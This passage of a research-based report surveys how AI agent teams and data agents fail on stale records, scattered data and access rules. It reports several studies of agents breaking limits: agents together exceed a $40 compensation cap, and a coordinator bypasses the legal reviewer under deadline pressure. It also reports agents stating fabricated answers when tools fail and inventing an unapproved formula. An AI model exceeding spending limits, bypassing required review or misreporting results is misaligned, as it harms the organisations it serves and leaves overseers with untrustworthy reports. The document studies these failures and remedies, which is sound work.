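A and M are matrices because one type of error can turn into another. REPA multiplies them along each path through the system and adds the results. To use single numbers instead of matrices as an example, if one agent passes on 60% of a difference and the next passes on 50% of what it receives, 30% reaches the final answer. If a parallel path contributes another 20%, the total is 50%.

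REPA's ranking of set-ups by how strongly they respond to an error had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that went straight from the inserted error to the final answer. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the response, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. Its practical use is therefore to show where a correction would help most. Giving retrieved documents only to the agent that REPA selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over teams without documents and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that models process). The tests used modest models answering questions, so the results may not carry over to leading models that take actions.

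### Rules that no single agent breaks

A group of agents can also break a rule that each member appears to follow. In another of the EAIR workflows, five service agents deal with the same customer in turn. Each may pay up to $20 in compensation without asking, but the company's handbook limits the total to $40 per customer per quarter. No software enforces that limit. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents exceeded it, although each payment was within the $20 allowance.

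Missing information does not fully explain this. In one run, the billing agent read that earlier payments totaled $40 and paid another $10, and the next agent read $50 and paid $15. Ma and colleagues had pressured the agents to satisfy customers quickly, and the simulated customer was trying to collect as much as possible. Stronger pressure raised the violation rate, but it was 70% even under mild pressure.

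The contract workflow shows how work can fail to reach the only agent able to check it. A coordinating agent has to choose a legal, commercial or general reviewer for a software contract worth $180,000 a year, based only on the reviewers' own descriptions of their abilities. The contract allows the supplier to process data in any country, which company policy forbids without special safeguards. Only the legal reviewer can open the policy. In 149 of 240 runs (62%), the coordinator sent the contract to one of the other reviewers.

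Ma and colleagues designed the scenario to encourage the coordinator to bypass the legal reviewer. The coordinator had a 12-hour deadline, an earlier missed deadline and little budget left for specialists, while the legal reviewer quoted several days. When the researchers relaxed the deadline, the coordinator bypassed the legal reviewer in 20% of runs instead of 77%. The rate also varied by model, from 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 92% for Mistral Large 3. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of how often this happens in real companies. The whole chain of failures continued through to approval in only 6 of the 240 runs. Still, the approving agent received a summary without the reviewer's name, so it could not easily tell that the wrong reviewer had done the work.

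Changes to the workflows removed most of these failures. A language model diagnosed the faults from the logs, and other models wrote and reviewed the repairs. In 100 new runs, 20 for each of the five workflows, the original failure occurred three times, all in the discount workflow. The retest used only one model, and new audits found 30 other problems in the repaired workflows.

### When more agents reduce error

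If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time and costs three times as much as one agent. A group of n agents whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to roughly n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent agents.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents using the same model, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. Ten agents together answered 67.6% of forecasting questions correctly and one agent answered 70.2%, but the difference was within the margin of error. The correlation fell to 0.40 between agents from different model families, so ten of them were worth about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of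 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even two perfect forecasters with identical probabilities would have errors with a correlation of 1. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across three datasets outside forecasting that more accurate models make similar mistakes, and that models from the same developer resemble one another more. Changing supplier therefore helps somewhat, but it doesn't make errors independent. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 portfolio agents, recommends combining several models with conventional optimisation programs that don't use a language model.

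Different models don't help if they all read the same faulty source. In a case that Ma and colleagues describe but did not test, procurement, product and finance each approve a purchase based on the same dashboard, and the file then records three independent confirmations. Debate between agents may not help either. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models remained more independent.

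Teams do better when the work can be split into parts that agents do separately. In tests by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams completed 63% of financial analysis tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent, because different agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. On Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, while teams succeeded between 17% and 35% of the time.

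Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this threshold their most robust finding, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Their strictest statistical test supports only the finding that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too. The finding relevant to the threshold, that extra agents help less on such tasks, does not pass that test (p = 0.105). There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. On office tasks, debating peers improved slightly on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. On command-line tasks, the centralised team did worse than a single agent that succeeded only 34% of the time.

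The number of agents matters less if they don't have to read everything the others write. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents post short messages to a shared space and no agent has a fixed job. Performance on web research kept improving up to 128 agents, and agents increasingly combined evidence that others had found. Seven working agents scored 19.4% with or without an additional agent that failed at every step. But that agent produced only error messages and therefore posted nothing. An agent with an out-of-date price would post it like any other finding, and the others could build on it.

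## What happens when an agent acts on stale or wrong records?

The manufacturer's stale price of €4.10 made its order look cheaper than it was, but didn't change the quantity, because the instruction fixed that at 240 bearings. When an agent uses the price to decide how much to buy, a stale price makes both the quantity and the total wrong. An agent's chance of noticing a defect depends on the kind of defect, since some are obvious to anyone who reads the record and others can't be detected from the record alone.

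### What reveals a defect

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 types of error in databases and groups them as missing, incorrect or redundant data. It treats an outlier only as a hint of an error, because an unusual value may be correct. The three groups suit someone cleaning a database, but for an agent about to act, it is more useful to ask what the agent would have to see to notice the error.

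| Defect | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | The price field is empty | The record itself, unless somebody filled the gap with a number such as 0 or −99 |
| Renamed field | "Price" becomes "list price" after an update | The record's structure, compared with the expected one |
| Contradiction | One system lists €4.10 and another €4.70 | A second record |
| Conflicting duplicates | One supplier appears twice with different payment terms | A second record, once somebody has matched the two |
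| Superseded record | Last year's contract is still on file beside the new one | The newer record, or a version number |
| Stale value | €4.10 was correct last year | Only the metadata, in this case the date |
| Changed unit | The price is now per box of ten, but the record doesn't say so | Only metadata that state the unit |
| Plausible outlier | A typing error turns €4.70 into €5.70 | Only the value's origin or history |

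The same defect can belong in different rows, depending on which files the agent reads. The price of €4.10 is a contradiction if the agent reads both files and a stale value if it reads only one. The agent is more likely to read only one when the files are in separate databases.

Concern about such defects predates AI agents. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues used the term "data cascades" for data problems that lead to later failures in high-stakes AI systems. An agent may cause such a failure within seconds of reading a faulty record, for example by placing an order based on it.

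### What a stale cost does to an order

Suppose a shop sells an item for $10, unsold stock is worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The shop orders q units. With probability 1 − q/100, demand reaches q and the shop sells everything. Otherwise it sells whatever customers ask for, which is q/2 on average. Expected sales are therefore:

q(1 − q/100) + (q/100)(q/2) = q − q²/200

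If each unit costs c dollars, the expected profit is:

10(q − q²/200) − cq = (10 − c)q − q²/20

One more unit adds about (10 − c) − q/10 to the profit. This falls to zero at q = 10(10 − c), which is the best order.

At the true cost of $8, the best order is 20 units and the expected profit is 2 × 20 − 20²/20, or $20. If the record shows an old cost of $5, an agent that calculates correctly orders 50 units, with a calculated expected profit of $125. But the shop pays $8 per unit, so the expected result is 2 × 50 − 50²/20, a loss of $25.

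The stale record has cost the shop $45 compared with the best order. In this example, the loss is five times the square of the error in the recorded cost, so a $1 error loses $5 and a $3 error loses $45, whether the record is too high or too low. If the true cost has fallen to $5 and the record still shows $8, the shop orders 20 units and earns $80 on average instead of $125. That loss is harder to find because it comes from sales the shop never made.

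### The SARC-DQ experiment

In *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) gave language models an ordering task of this kind. The working paper has a single author, uses one synthetic task, and tests a safeguard he designed himself.

The agent received the values in each record, such as the price, and an explicit rule for calculating the best order, but not the metadata. Besanson planted eight kinds of defect, one for each row of the table above. For each defective record, the same agent also placed an order at the true price, and Besanson applied the same random demand to both orders. The difference in cost is the loss caused by the defect. An order counted as materially wrong if this loss was at least 0.5% of the cost of the correct order.

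He ran the task with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which costs about 15 times as much as Haiku. When the records had defects that he had classed as visible only in the metadata, Haiku placed materially wrong orders in 60% of episodes and Fable in 62%, a difference well within the margin of error. No model explicitly warned about the data, and the models expressed doubt no more often with defective records than with correct ones.

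The design almost guarantees this result because all four models could apply the rule, so they calculated the right order for the wrong price. A formula that uses no language model and assumes the best order for the displayed price predicted the error rates to within 1.5 percentage points on average. The experiment therefore shows that a better model can't recover information it never receives, but not that better models ignore warnings. The 60% also depends on the low threshold of 0.5%. With the strictest threshold Besanson tried, the formula's average error rate fell from 62% to 33%.

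A less competent agent can be less exposed to stale records, an effect Besanson calls the "incompetence shield". In a pilot with Sonnet 5, Besanson first left out the ordering rule. The agent's orders hardly responded to the price, and stale prices caused no materially wrong orders. With the rule, the agent followed the price almost perfectly, and 42% of its orders on stale prices were materially wrong.

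Being less affected by wrong records is a poor reason to prefer a weaker agent. The agent without the rule lost $2,520 compared with ideal orders even when the prices were correct. In the shop example, suppose the true cost is $5 half the time and $8 half the time. An agent that always orders 20 units earns $50 on average, whatever the record shows. An agent that follows the records earns $72.50 on average when they are correct, and $45 less each time they show the wrong one of the two costs. It earns more than the first agent as long as fewer than half the records are wrong.

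### A check before the action

Besanson's remedy is a program that checks the record's metadata before the order goes out. Its rules cover the record's maximum age, origin, required fields, structure and agreement with other sources. If a record breaks a rule, the program can block the order, refer it to a person, or replace the value with one from a controlled store of trusted data. The program never changes the original database, and it logs which records each order relied on.

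He gives an upper limit for the share of actions that a defect makes materially wrong. Without the check the limit is ερ, and with it:

ερ(1 − ds)

Here ε is the probability that the data behind an action contain a material defect, and ρ is the highest probability that such a defect materially changes the action. The check detects a defect with probability d and then substitutes a correct value with probability s. Suppose 5% of records are defective and up to 60% of those defects change the order. Up to 3% of orders are then wrong, or 60 out of 2,000 a day. If the check detects 90% of defects and corrects 80% of those, ds is 0.72 and the limit falls to 0.84%, or about 17 orders a day.

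Few organisations know their own ε. Besanson cites Nagle, Redman and Sammon (2017), who found at least one critical error in 47% of newly created business records. However, an error in a field the agent doesn't use won't change its order.

The value of d varies widely by type of defect. Besanson compared the check with a reader that saw only the values, using 100 defective episodes of each type. The check caught every stale record and every renamed field, and the reader caught none of either. The check also caught every missing field, while the reader caught 72%. Both caught every contradiction and every superseded record, because a second record revealed the problem. Neither caught any changed units, plausible outliers or conflicting duplicates. The check had no rules for units or outliers, and it did not compare duplicates filed under different keys.

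The check caught five of the eight defect types but did not save money overall. Besanson had predicted that it would recover at least 80% of the losses across all defects, but it recovered −4%, or effectively nothing. Changed units accounted for 83% of the loss that a perfect check could have recovered. Without them, the check would have recovered 62%. The formula does not reflect this because it counts wrong orders and ignores what each one costs, so an organisation deciding which rules to write first should start with the defects that cost most.

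The evidence that the check reduced losses from stale records is weaker than the evidence that it detected them. The average loss from stale records fell from $134 to about zero, but the 95% interval around the $134 ran from −$32 to $305, so the original loss may have been due to chance. The check blocked no correct records, so the experiment provides little evidence about the cost of false alarms. The check also depends on metadata, and it could no longer recognise stale records when Besanson erased the dates. He registered four main predictions in advance and reports that three of them failed as written.

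### Other tests with planted faults

Larger benchmarks add faults to longer tasks, though they rarely isolate stale records. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on existing benchmarks, with faults added to users' requests (such as contradictory instructions) or to tools' results (such as failed calls, incomplete data and wrong facts). Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, and faulty tool results did more harm than confusing requests. GPT-5.2, for example, completed 81% of one set of tasks without faults, 72% with confusing requests and 61% with faulty tool results.

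Models that reason at length were no more robust than others. They often took the false information as an important clue and built an argument around it. However, the researchers tuned the faults to do as much damage as possible to one strong model, o3, while keeping the tasks solvable. Everyday faults would probably do less. (Some of the researchers work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops one of the tested models.)

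Failed tool calls lowered the success rate more than any other tool fault in that benchmark, but a success rate doesn't show whether the agent admitted the failure. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded this separately in 2,100 runs by four agents working with real files and small databases. When the system denied access, the agents reported the problem or gave no result in 78% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 15%. When a tool returned plausible but degraded data, for example with half the rows missing, they stated a wrong answer in 38%. One agent added up only half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four, gave wrong answers in 27% of these degraded-data runs, compared with 5.5% across all faults.

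*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found the same difference in 120 short scenarios with five agent set-ups. On average, the agents handled between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 visible tool faults correctly, but only about 5 out of 10 cases of stale or contradictory data. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. They didn't help with stale data, where its score went from 4 to 3, because asking the same system again returns the same old value. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data scenarios themselves and describe the findings as a hypothesis.

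### Do agents use metadata when they have it?

Besanson's agents never had the chance to use metadata. Agents in other experiments did, and the effect ranged from slight to almost complete.

The best results come from cases where the agent has both the old and the new record. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) asked two models 468 questions, such as which team an athlete plays for now, and supplied both the outdated and the current statements. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7% correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 68.4%. With the year shown beside each statement, they reached 98.3% and 95.7%. Putting the newest statement first instead lowered Qwen's accuracy to 33%, from 56% with an ordinary similarity search. The models only answered questions and took no actions, and all the dates were correct.

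A warning helps much less when the agent has no better record to use. For *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted false answers in web search results. Many were once true, such as Olaf Scholz being German chancellor. Across 14 models, agents repeated the planted answer 68% of the time, and 56% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, still repeated it in roughly half of cases.

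Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce this repetition in six of the models, which initially repeated 75.4% of the planted answers. Labeling the results as low in reliability reduced the rate to 70.3%, and telling the agents to verify conflicting results reduced it to 70.0%. The agents could verify by searching again, but the new results presumably contained the same planted answer. Telling the agents to compare results with their own knowledge reduced the rate to 67.6%, but it also reduced accuracy with genuine results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Across the search and calculation tests, agents that repeated a planted answer warned the user only 4.2% of the time.

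Smaller tests also show that metadata have some effect. In *TRAP* (2026), an agent acted on an out-of-date result in all ten trials when its age was hidden and in six of ten when its age was visible. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that removing a marker from an earlier benchmark lowered accuracy by up to 14 points, so explicit labels such as "outdated" help. But agents can overlook a plain date. In one of Mazumder and Lia's scenarios, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, with the year in the record. Three of the five set-ups presented it as current. *STALE* (2026) found that even an agent that recognises a memory as outdated may fail to apply the new fact.

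A warning does little without the correct value, as in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment. A date lets an agent choose between two prices, but if the agent has only the old price, the date helps only if the agent stops, asks or looks elsewhere, and many agents don't. A program outside the model can enforce the stop by holding the order back.

Metadata can also be lost before it reaches the agent. Graphiti, a memory system for agents, marks superseded facts as invalid, but in Murshed's tests its default search did not use those marks. The same model answered 59% of questions correctly with the default search and 89% when the search listed valid facts first.

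### Fresher records and later actions

An organisation can also reduce stale records by refreshing its copies of data on a schedule. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested this with 180 questions about a simulated company's software licences, users, prices and contracts. When the agent worked from copies first made 28 days earlier, it gave 45 answers that had been true when the data were copied but no longer were. With scheduled refreshes, it gave four. When the copies were one day old, it gave seven such answers with or without refreshes. The study used one model and synthetic data.

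The four remaining errors all involved prices, which the system refreshed weekly. Contract terms were 29 days old and caused no errors in that run, because contracts rarely changed. Refresh schedules should therefore depend on how often each kind of record changes rather than how old the record is.

Refreshing a record before a decision can't prevent every error, because the record can change before the action takes effect. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the probability that a fact still holds after time t as e^(−λt), assuming it changes at a constant rate λ. Suppose a price changes once every 100 days on average, the agent's copy is seven days old, and the order takes effect three days later. The copy is then ten days old, and the chance that it is still right is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Refreshing the price at the moment of decision raises this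 to e^(−0.03), or about 97%. The remaining 3% is the chance that the price changes after the decision, which fresher data can't reduce.

Only news that arrives after the decision can reduce that remaining risk. Merimi and colleagues tested this with 128 invented decisions, such as restaurant bookings. Later events made half of the decisions wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 50% of cases without further news and in 99% with the relevant items. The much smaller Ministral 8B reached only 59% with the same items, partly because it abandoned sound plans over disruptions that would end in time. An order that ships days after the agent places it therefore needs a second check shortly before the buyer's deadline for changing it.

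## Do written definitions help agents work across scattered data?

An agent can read only current, correct records and still reach a wrong answer if it misjudges which records in different systems describe the same thing or what a figure measures. Written definitions can supply this information. Researchers have tested them mostly with agents that answer business questions by writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

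### Matching records and choosing meanings

Suppose one database lists a book as bid_123 and another lists its reviews under bref_123. To find the book's average rating, an agent has to join the two tables by pairing the rows that refer to the same book. If it joins them on the exact identifiers, it finds no pairs. The empty result at least reveals the problem, and the agent can remove the prefixes and try again.

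A partial mismatch is harder to notice. Suppose a scanner sometimes confuses 0 with O, and an identifier contains five such characters, each with a 10% chance of being wrong in each table. The two copies of a character agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. All five agree in 0.82⁵, or 37%, of cases. A query for the total value of all contracts would then leave out nearly two-thirds of them and still return a normal-looking total.

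Choosing the right meaning of a term is a problem even within one system. Suppose the manufacturer took orders worth €500,000 in March, customers cancelled €40,000 of them, and others returned goods worth €25,000. Revenue for March is €500,000, €460,000 or €435,000, depending on the definition, and each figure is right for some purpose. The analytics vendor Hex built a simulated company to test agents on this kind of question. According to Hex's *Introducing DataBench*, from August 2026, five columns in the company's data could be read as revenue, and finance, marketing and operations each use a different one.

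A valid query can return a wrong number. Suppose a table records the manufacturer's stock of a bearing once a day, and the stock has been 120 units every day for three years. A query that adds up the quantity column returns 131,520 bearings. The database gives no error, because adding up a column of numbers is a valid operation. The correct query would use only the latest day. If 90 bearings leave the warehouse each week, a purchasing agent using the wrong total would calculate that the stock will last 28 years. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, found that models often made this mistake with a sample retail database and overstated stock about a thousandfold.

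### How well agents cope

The Data Agent Benchmark tests agents on scattered data. To build it, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026, *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*) interviewed six companies that were building data agents and reproduced the problems the companies described. The researchers altered identifiers in public datasets, moved some values into free text, and split the tables among different database systems. The benchmark has 104 questions, 17 datasets and four database systems. The researchers work at two American universities and at PromptQL, which sells data agents.

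Three agents answered each question five times. GPT-5.5 was right on the first try 57% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. With five tries, no agent scored above 70%. Scores by dataset ranged from 93% on book reviews for all three agents to zero on patents, where dates were worded in many different ways. The scoring was lenient because an answer passed if it contained the right result, even if it also contained wrong statements.

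Newer agents may do much better. Hex wrote that recent attempts at the benchmark scored around 85% or more, but that figure may refer to an earlier version with only 54 questions.

The agents usually found the right tables. Only 11% of wrong answers came from choosing the wrong data, while 57% came from errors in carrying out a sound plan and 31% from a faulty plan. In one case, a text search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", so the agent assigned patients the wrong sex. In another, an agent averaged the books' average ratings instead of their individual reviews. If one book has 100 reviews averaging 4 stars and another has a single 5-star review, the agent's method gives 4.5 and the correct one gives 4.01.

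GPT-5 sorted the errors by cause, and a human reviewer fully agreed with it on only 20 of 30 runs. A second model attributed 44% of wrong answers to execution and 42% to planning, so the split between these two is uncertain. Like GPT-5, it attributed only a small share, 13%, to wrong data. Agents often kept to their first plan after the data had contradicted it, according to *Evals for Data Agents*, which includes notes on a talk by Shankar.

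In the main test, the agents had a description of each database and a file of hints that flagged the altered data and explained specialist terms. Removing the hints raised accuracy by two points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one point for GPT-5.5, and lowered it by four for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Removing both the hints and the descriptions lowered accuracy by two to five points. Differences this small could be due to chance. The agents partly made up for the missing descriptions by exploring more, making three to nine more tool calls per question.

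In some cases, the hints helped or hurt more than they did on average. One agent found the right answer, then replaced it with a wrong one after reading a hint about damaged identifiers that applied only to other questions. On a dataset of government contracts, agents learned from the hints that they had to repair identifiers row by row. Without the hints, they never discovered the damage, did less checking and gave wrong answers.

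### Errors in a clean warehouse

Agents also struggle when the data are consistent. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York with 81 million orders and 235 database tables. It leaves out obsolete tables and contradictory figures so that each question has one right answer. Three consultants who advised on the design called this omission the biggest difference between the simulation and their customers' systems. The researchers work at TextQL, another vendor of data agents.

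The 210 tasks include banning fraudulent accounts, forecasting costs and allocating budgets, and the simulation calculates the consequences of each decision. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 14 models tested in September 2026. It solved 34.8% of the tasks, scoring at least 95 out of 100 on each, and its average score across all tasks was 59.5.

In many failed runs, the agent applied sound methods to the wrong record or quantity. One task was to determine whether discounts had paid off among members and non-members. When a bank declines a member's card, the member keeps the benefits for only seven days, but the contract stays on record for weeks. The agent counted everyone with a contract as a member in 24 failed runs, and in seven of these it got every other figure right to within a few dollars. In the three successful runs, it worked out membership from the billing history and checked the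 result against orders that had received a member benefit.

In other runs, the agent pursued the wrong goal. One group of tasks required it to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses, which the company pays to avoid higher "surge" rates at busy times. GPT-6 Astra cut the bonuses that bought the fewest courier hours, and its plan lost $86,281. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out from the data what the bonuses were for, and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. Telling the agent in the prompt what the bonuses were for, and that the company had withheld some at random as an experiment, raised the average score from 18.5 to 61.7.

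Argo-Bench has no messy version for comparison, so it can't show how much further accuracy would fall in a typical company. Some of its tasks, such as forecasting, would be hard even with perfect definitions. But it shows that many errors would remain after removing inconsistencies from the data.

### What a semantic layer contains

A semantic layer is a written or executable statement of what an organisation's measures, tables and joins mean. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, describes it as a mapping between business concepts and the physical database. When a user asks for "revenue by region", the semantic layer specifies the columns, the formula and the permitted joins.

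Rumiantsau and Fokeev give examples from their retail database, which ends in 2009:

| Type of entry | Example | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of table | "Sales" means online sales unless the user specifies otherwise | The query adds in shop sales |
| Formula | Return rate is units returned divided by units sold | The model invents a plausible formula |
| Meaning of a term | "Region" means the customer's region | The query groups sales by the shop's region |
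| Data convention | Stock is the latest daily count | The query adds up every day's count |
| Reference date | "Last quarter" counts back from 31 December 2009 | The query looks for recent data and finds none |

A semantic layer can be a plain document that the model reads with the question, or software that writes the SQL. With the software, the model requests a measure such as "return rate" by name, and the program inserts the approved formula. This prevents the model from getting the formula wrong, though it can still choose the wrong measure. If the measure doesn't exist, the program returns an error.

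Software of this kind covers only the questions its designers planned for. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) describes QUVI, an agent with a semantic layer that can't express every query. The agent typically asks the layer for several pieces of SQL, reads their column names and formulas, and writes the final query itself. This lets it answer more questions, but it can again make mistakes in the query.

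### The effect of one short document

Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, but they tested the plain-document version. In an experiment from April 2026, they gave three models 100 questions about the retail database. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the schema (the list of tables and columns) and once with a short document of definitions added. Each time, it had one attempt to write a query and couldn't look at the data first. The researchers excluded one question because its reference query ran out of memory.

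| Model | Schema only | Schema and document | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 23.2 |

The gains are too large to be chance. With Opus, 22 questions went from wrong to right and five went from right to wrong. The document was also cheap to produce compared with cleaning up a company's data. It is only a few pages long, although the paper describes it as a 4 KB file and gives its length as 8,969 characters, which is about twice that size.

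The gain probably won't be the same size at other companies. Rumiantsau and Fokeev deliberately included questions that depend on the database's conventions, where a document of conventions helps most. An analyst who knew the data wrote the document without seeing the final questions. The model that graded the answers came from the same family as two of the models tested, but it graded both conditions, so any bias should largely cancel out.

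They conclude that the document matters more than the choice of model. That holds for these three models, which were about equally good to begin with. The experiment does not test whether the document helps more than switching to a much stronger model.

Such definitions help people too. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite BIRD, an older benchmark in which researchers added a sentence of background knowledge to each question. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 35% to 55%, and human experts' from 72% to 93%.

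### Why the results differ

Cube's document added about 20 points, while the hints in the Data Agent Benchmark made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the agents in the benchmark could explore the data. A model that has to write a single query without seeing any data can't find out that the stock table has a row for every day, or that the last sale was in 2009. An agent with database access can find out both with a quick query, so a document stating them only saves it some querying.

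The two sets of notes also contained different kinds of information. Many of the benchmark's hints described damage that an agent could see in the data, such as different prefixes on book identifiers. Others explained specialist knowledge, such as the need to calculate a share's volatility from prices adjusted for splits and dividends, which a model may well have learned in training. But the rule that "sales" means online sales is one company's choice, and an agent could not work it out from the table names or general knowledge.

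Most agent errors on the Data Agent Benchmark also arose in planning or carrying out the calculation. A hint about identifiers would not stop an agent from matching "FEMALE" when it searches for "MALE".

No experiment has yet separated these explanations, and the remaining evidence is mixed. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention, with few details, an internal test in which an agent with tools and equivalent business knowledge did no better than a model with only the schema. But in Argo-Bench, where agents could explore freely, two sentences about courier bonuses still more than tripled their average score. The most plausible reading is that a written definition helps when it contains something the agent needs and would otherwise miss.

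### Telling an agent a rule and enforcing it

A definition in a prompt is advice, and the model may overlook it. This matters most for rules about who may see which data. For example, a chain of car dealers might let its western regional manager see figures only for western dealers. This is a row-level access rule, because it gives the manager access to only some rows of a table.

Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, tested such rules with 100 questions about invented data from car dealers. Pillai works at Cox Automotive, which sells software and services to dealers, and is the paper's only author. Four versions of a system used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8:

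| What the system had | Questions with access violations | Correct results | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 78% | 0% | 2,140 |
| Selected table descriptions | 53% | 0% | 1,574 |
| Approved definitions | 35% | 50% | 6,102 |
| Definitions, access rules and enforced checks | 0% | 95% | 10,714 |

The last version, GROUND, includes a program that inspects each query before it runs. If the query breaks a rule, the program returns a list of the violations, and the model has up to three chances to correct the query or decline the question. In a second test, with 40 questions about real vehicle-safety complaints, definitions alone left violations on 33% of questions and GROUND again had none. (Pillai also gives a range of 35% to 47% for definitions alone, but the results in the paper show only the 35% and 33%.)

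The comparison doesn't test Pillai's conclusion that only enforcement delivers compliance, because the version with definitions alone never received the access rules. It broke rules that nobody had told it about, much as the manufacturer's agent would break the unwritten rule on orders above €1,000. GROUND received the rules and enforced them, so its advantage combines the effects of knowing the rules and enforcing them.

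Another figure in the paper suggests that most of the effect came from telling the model the access rules. For 73 of the 82 questions that called for a query, or 89%, the model's first attempt passed the checks. A version with the access rules in its prompt and no checks would have settled the question, but Pillai did not include one.

The remaining 11% is still a good reason to enforce the rules, because at 2,000 queries a day, about 220 would break at least one. Enforcement also adds little overhead once the rules exist. GROUND used five times as many tokens as the schema-only version, but nearly all of the increase came from the long prompt of definitions and rules. It averaged only 0.15 retries per question and took about 1.3 times as long.

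The violation rate was zero partly because the program that corrected the queries used the same checks that later scored them. Any violation the checks missed would have counted as compliance. Checks also can't enforce a definition that nobody has written. In a harder test, one question was about year-over-year change, for which the semantic layer had no approved formula. Claude Opus 4.8 should have declined to answer, but it invented a formula in all three runs.

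Enforcing access rules does not make a weak model accurate either, even on data the user is allowed to see. With GROUND, the older open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B had no access violations in the harder test, but only 25% of its results were correct.

Enforced definitions can also change how agents fail. Rumiantsau and Fokeev describe a 2026 benchmark by dbt Labs, which also sells a semantic layer. Agents that had to work through the semantic layer usually failed by refusing to answer, while agents that wrote their own SQL usually failed by confidently giving wrong numbers. A refusal takes up somebody's time, but it doesn't lead to a wrong order.

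### Should organisations clean their data first?

Companies that sell data management often advise organisations to put their data in order before deploying agents. Others argue that models are improving so fast that this work will soon be unnecessary. The best evidence for that view comes from Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark of 547 questions about large databases. Tomitsuka and colleagues report that the top score rose from 23.8% at release to 96.7% by September 2026.

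However, stronger models account for only part of that rise. On XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard, which the benchmark's creators maintain, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 25.8% with a basic agent and 61.4% with an agent built by Meituan. QUVI, the agent with a written semantic layer, led all three versions of the benchmark in February 2026 and scored 94.15% on this one. The benchmark supplies well-prepared documentation for its databases, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can work without it.

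Its answer key was also unreliable. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 62.8% of the 121 questions with public reference queries. The audit used a version from before the benchmark's creators updated the reference queries in October 2025, so it is unclear how many errors remain. In a sample from BIRD, correcting the errors raised one agent's score from 62% to 81% and moved it from seventh place to first.

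Some of these errors came from confusion over definitions, which also leads agents to make mistakes. For one BIRD question about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, the annotators used a column that also included kindergarten.

Hex's benchmark offers better evidence that strong models can cope with messy data. Its simulated company renamed a sales channel without updating old records or documenting the change, so mobile orders seemed to collapse. In 31 of 32 runs, the agent discovered the new name and corrected the figures. Hex also had to change five tasks meant to be impossible, because Claude Fable 5 kept solving them correctly. But the agents had guides and a semantic layer for much of the data, so the results don't show that definitions are unnecessary.

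The renamed channel left traces in the data, because orders under the old name stopped when orders under the new one began. Other conventions leave no trace. If five columns could be revenue and nothing indicates which one finance uses, an agent that picks one at random will be right 20% of the time. A stronger model can rule out columns that make no sense, but it has no basis for choosing between two that fit the evidence equally well. It has to get the answer from somebody or report that it can't determine which column is right.

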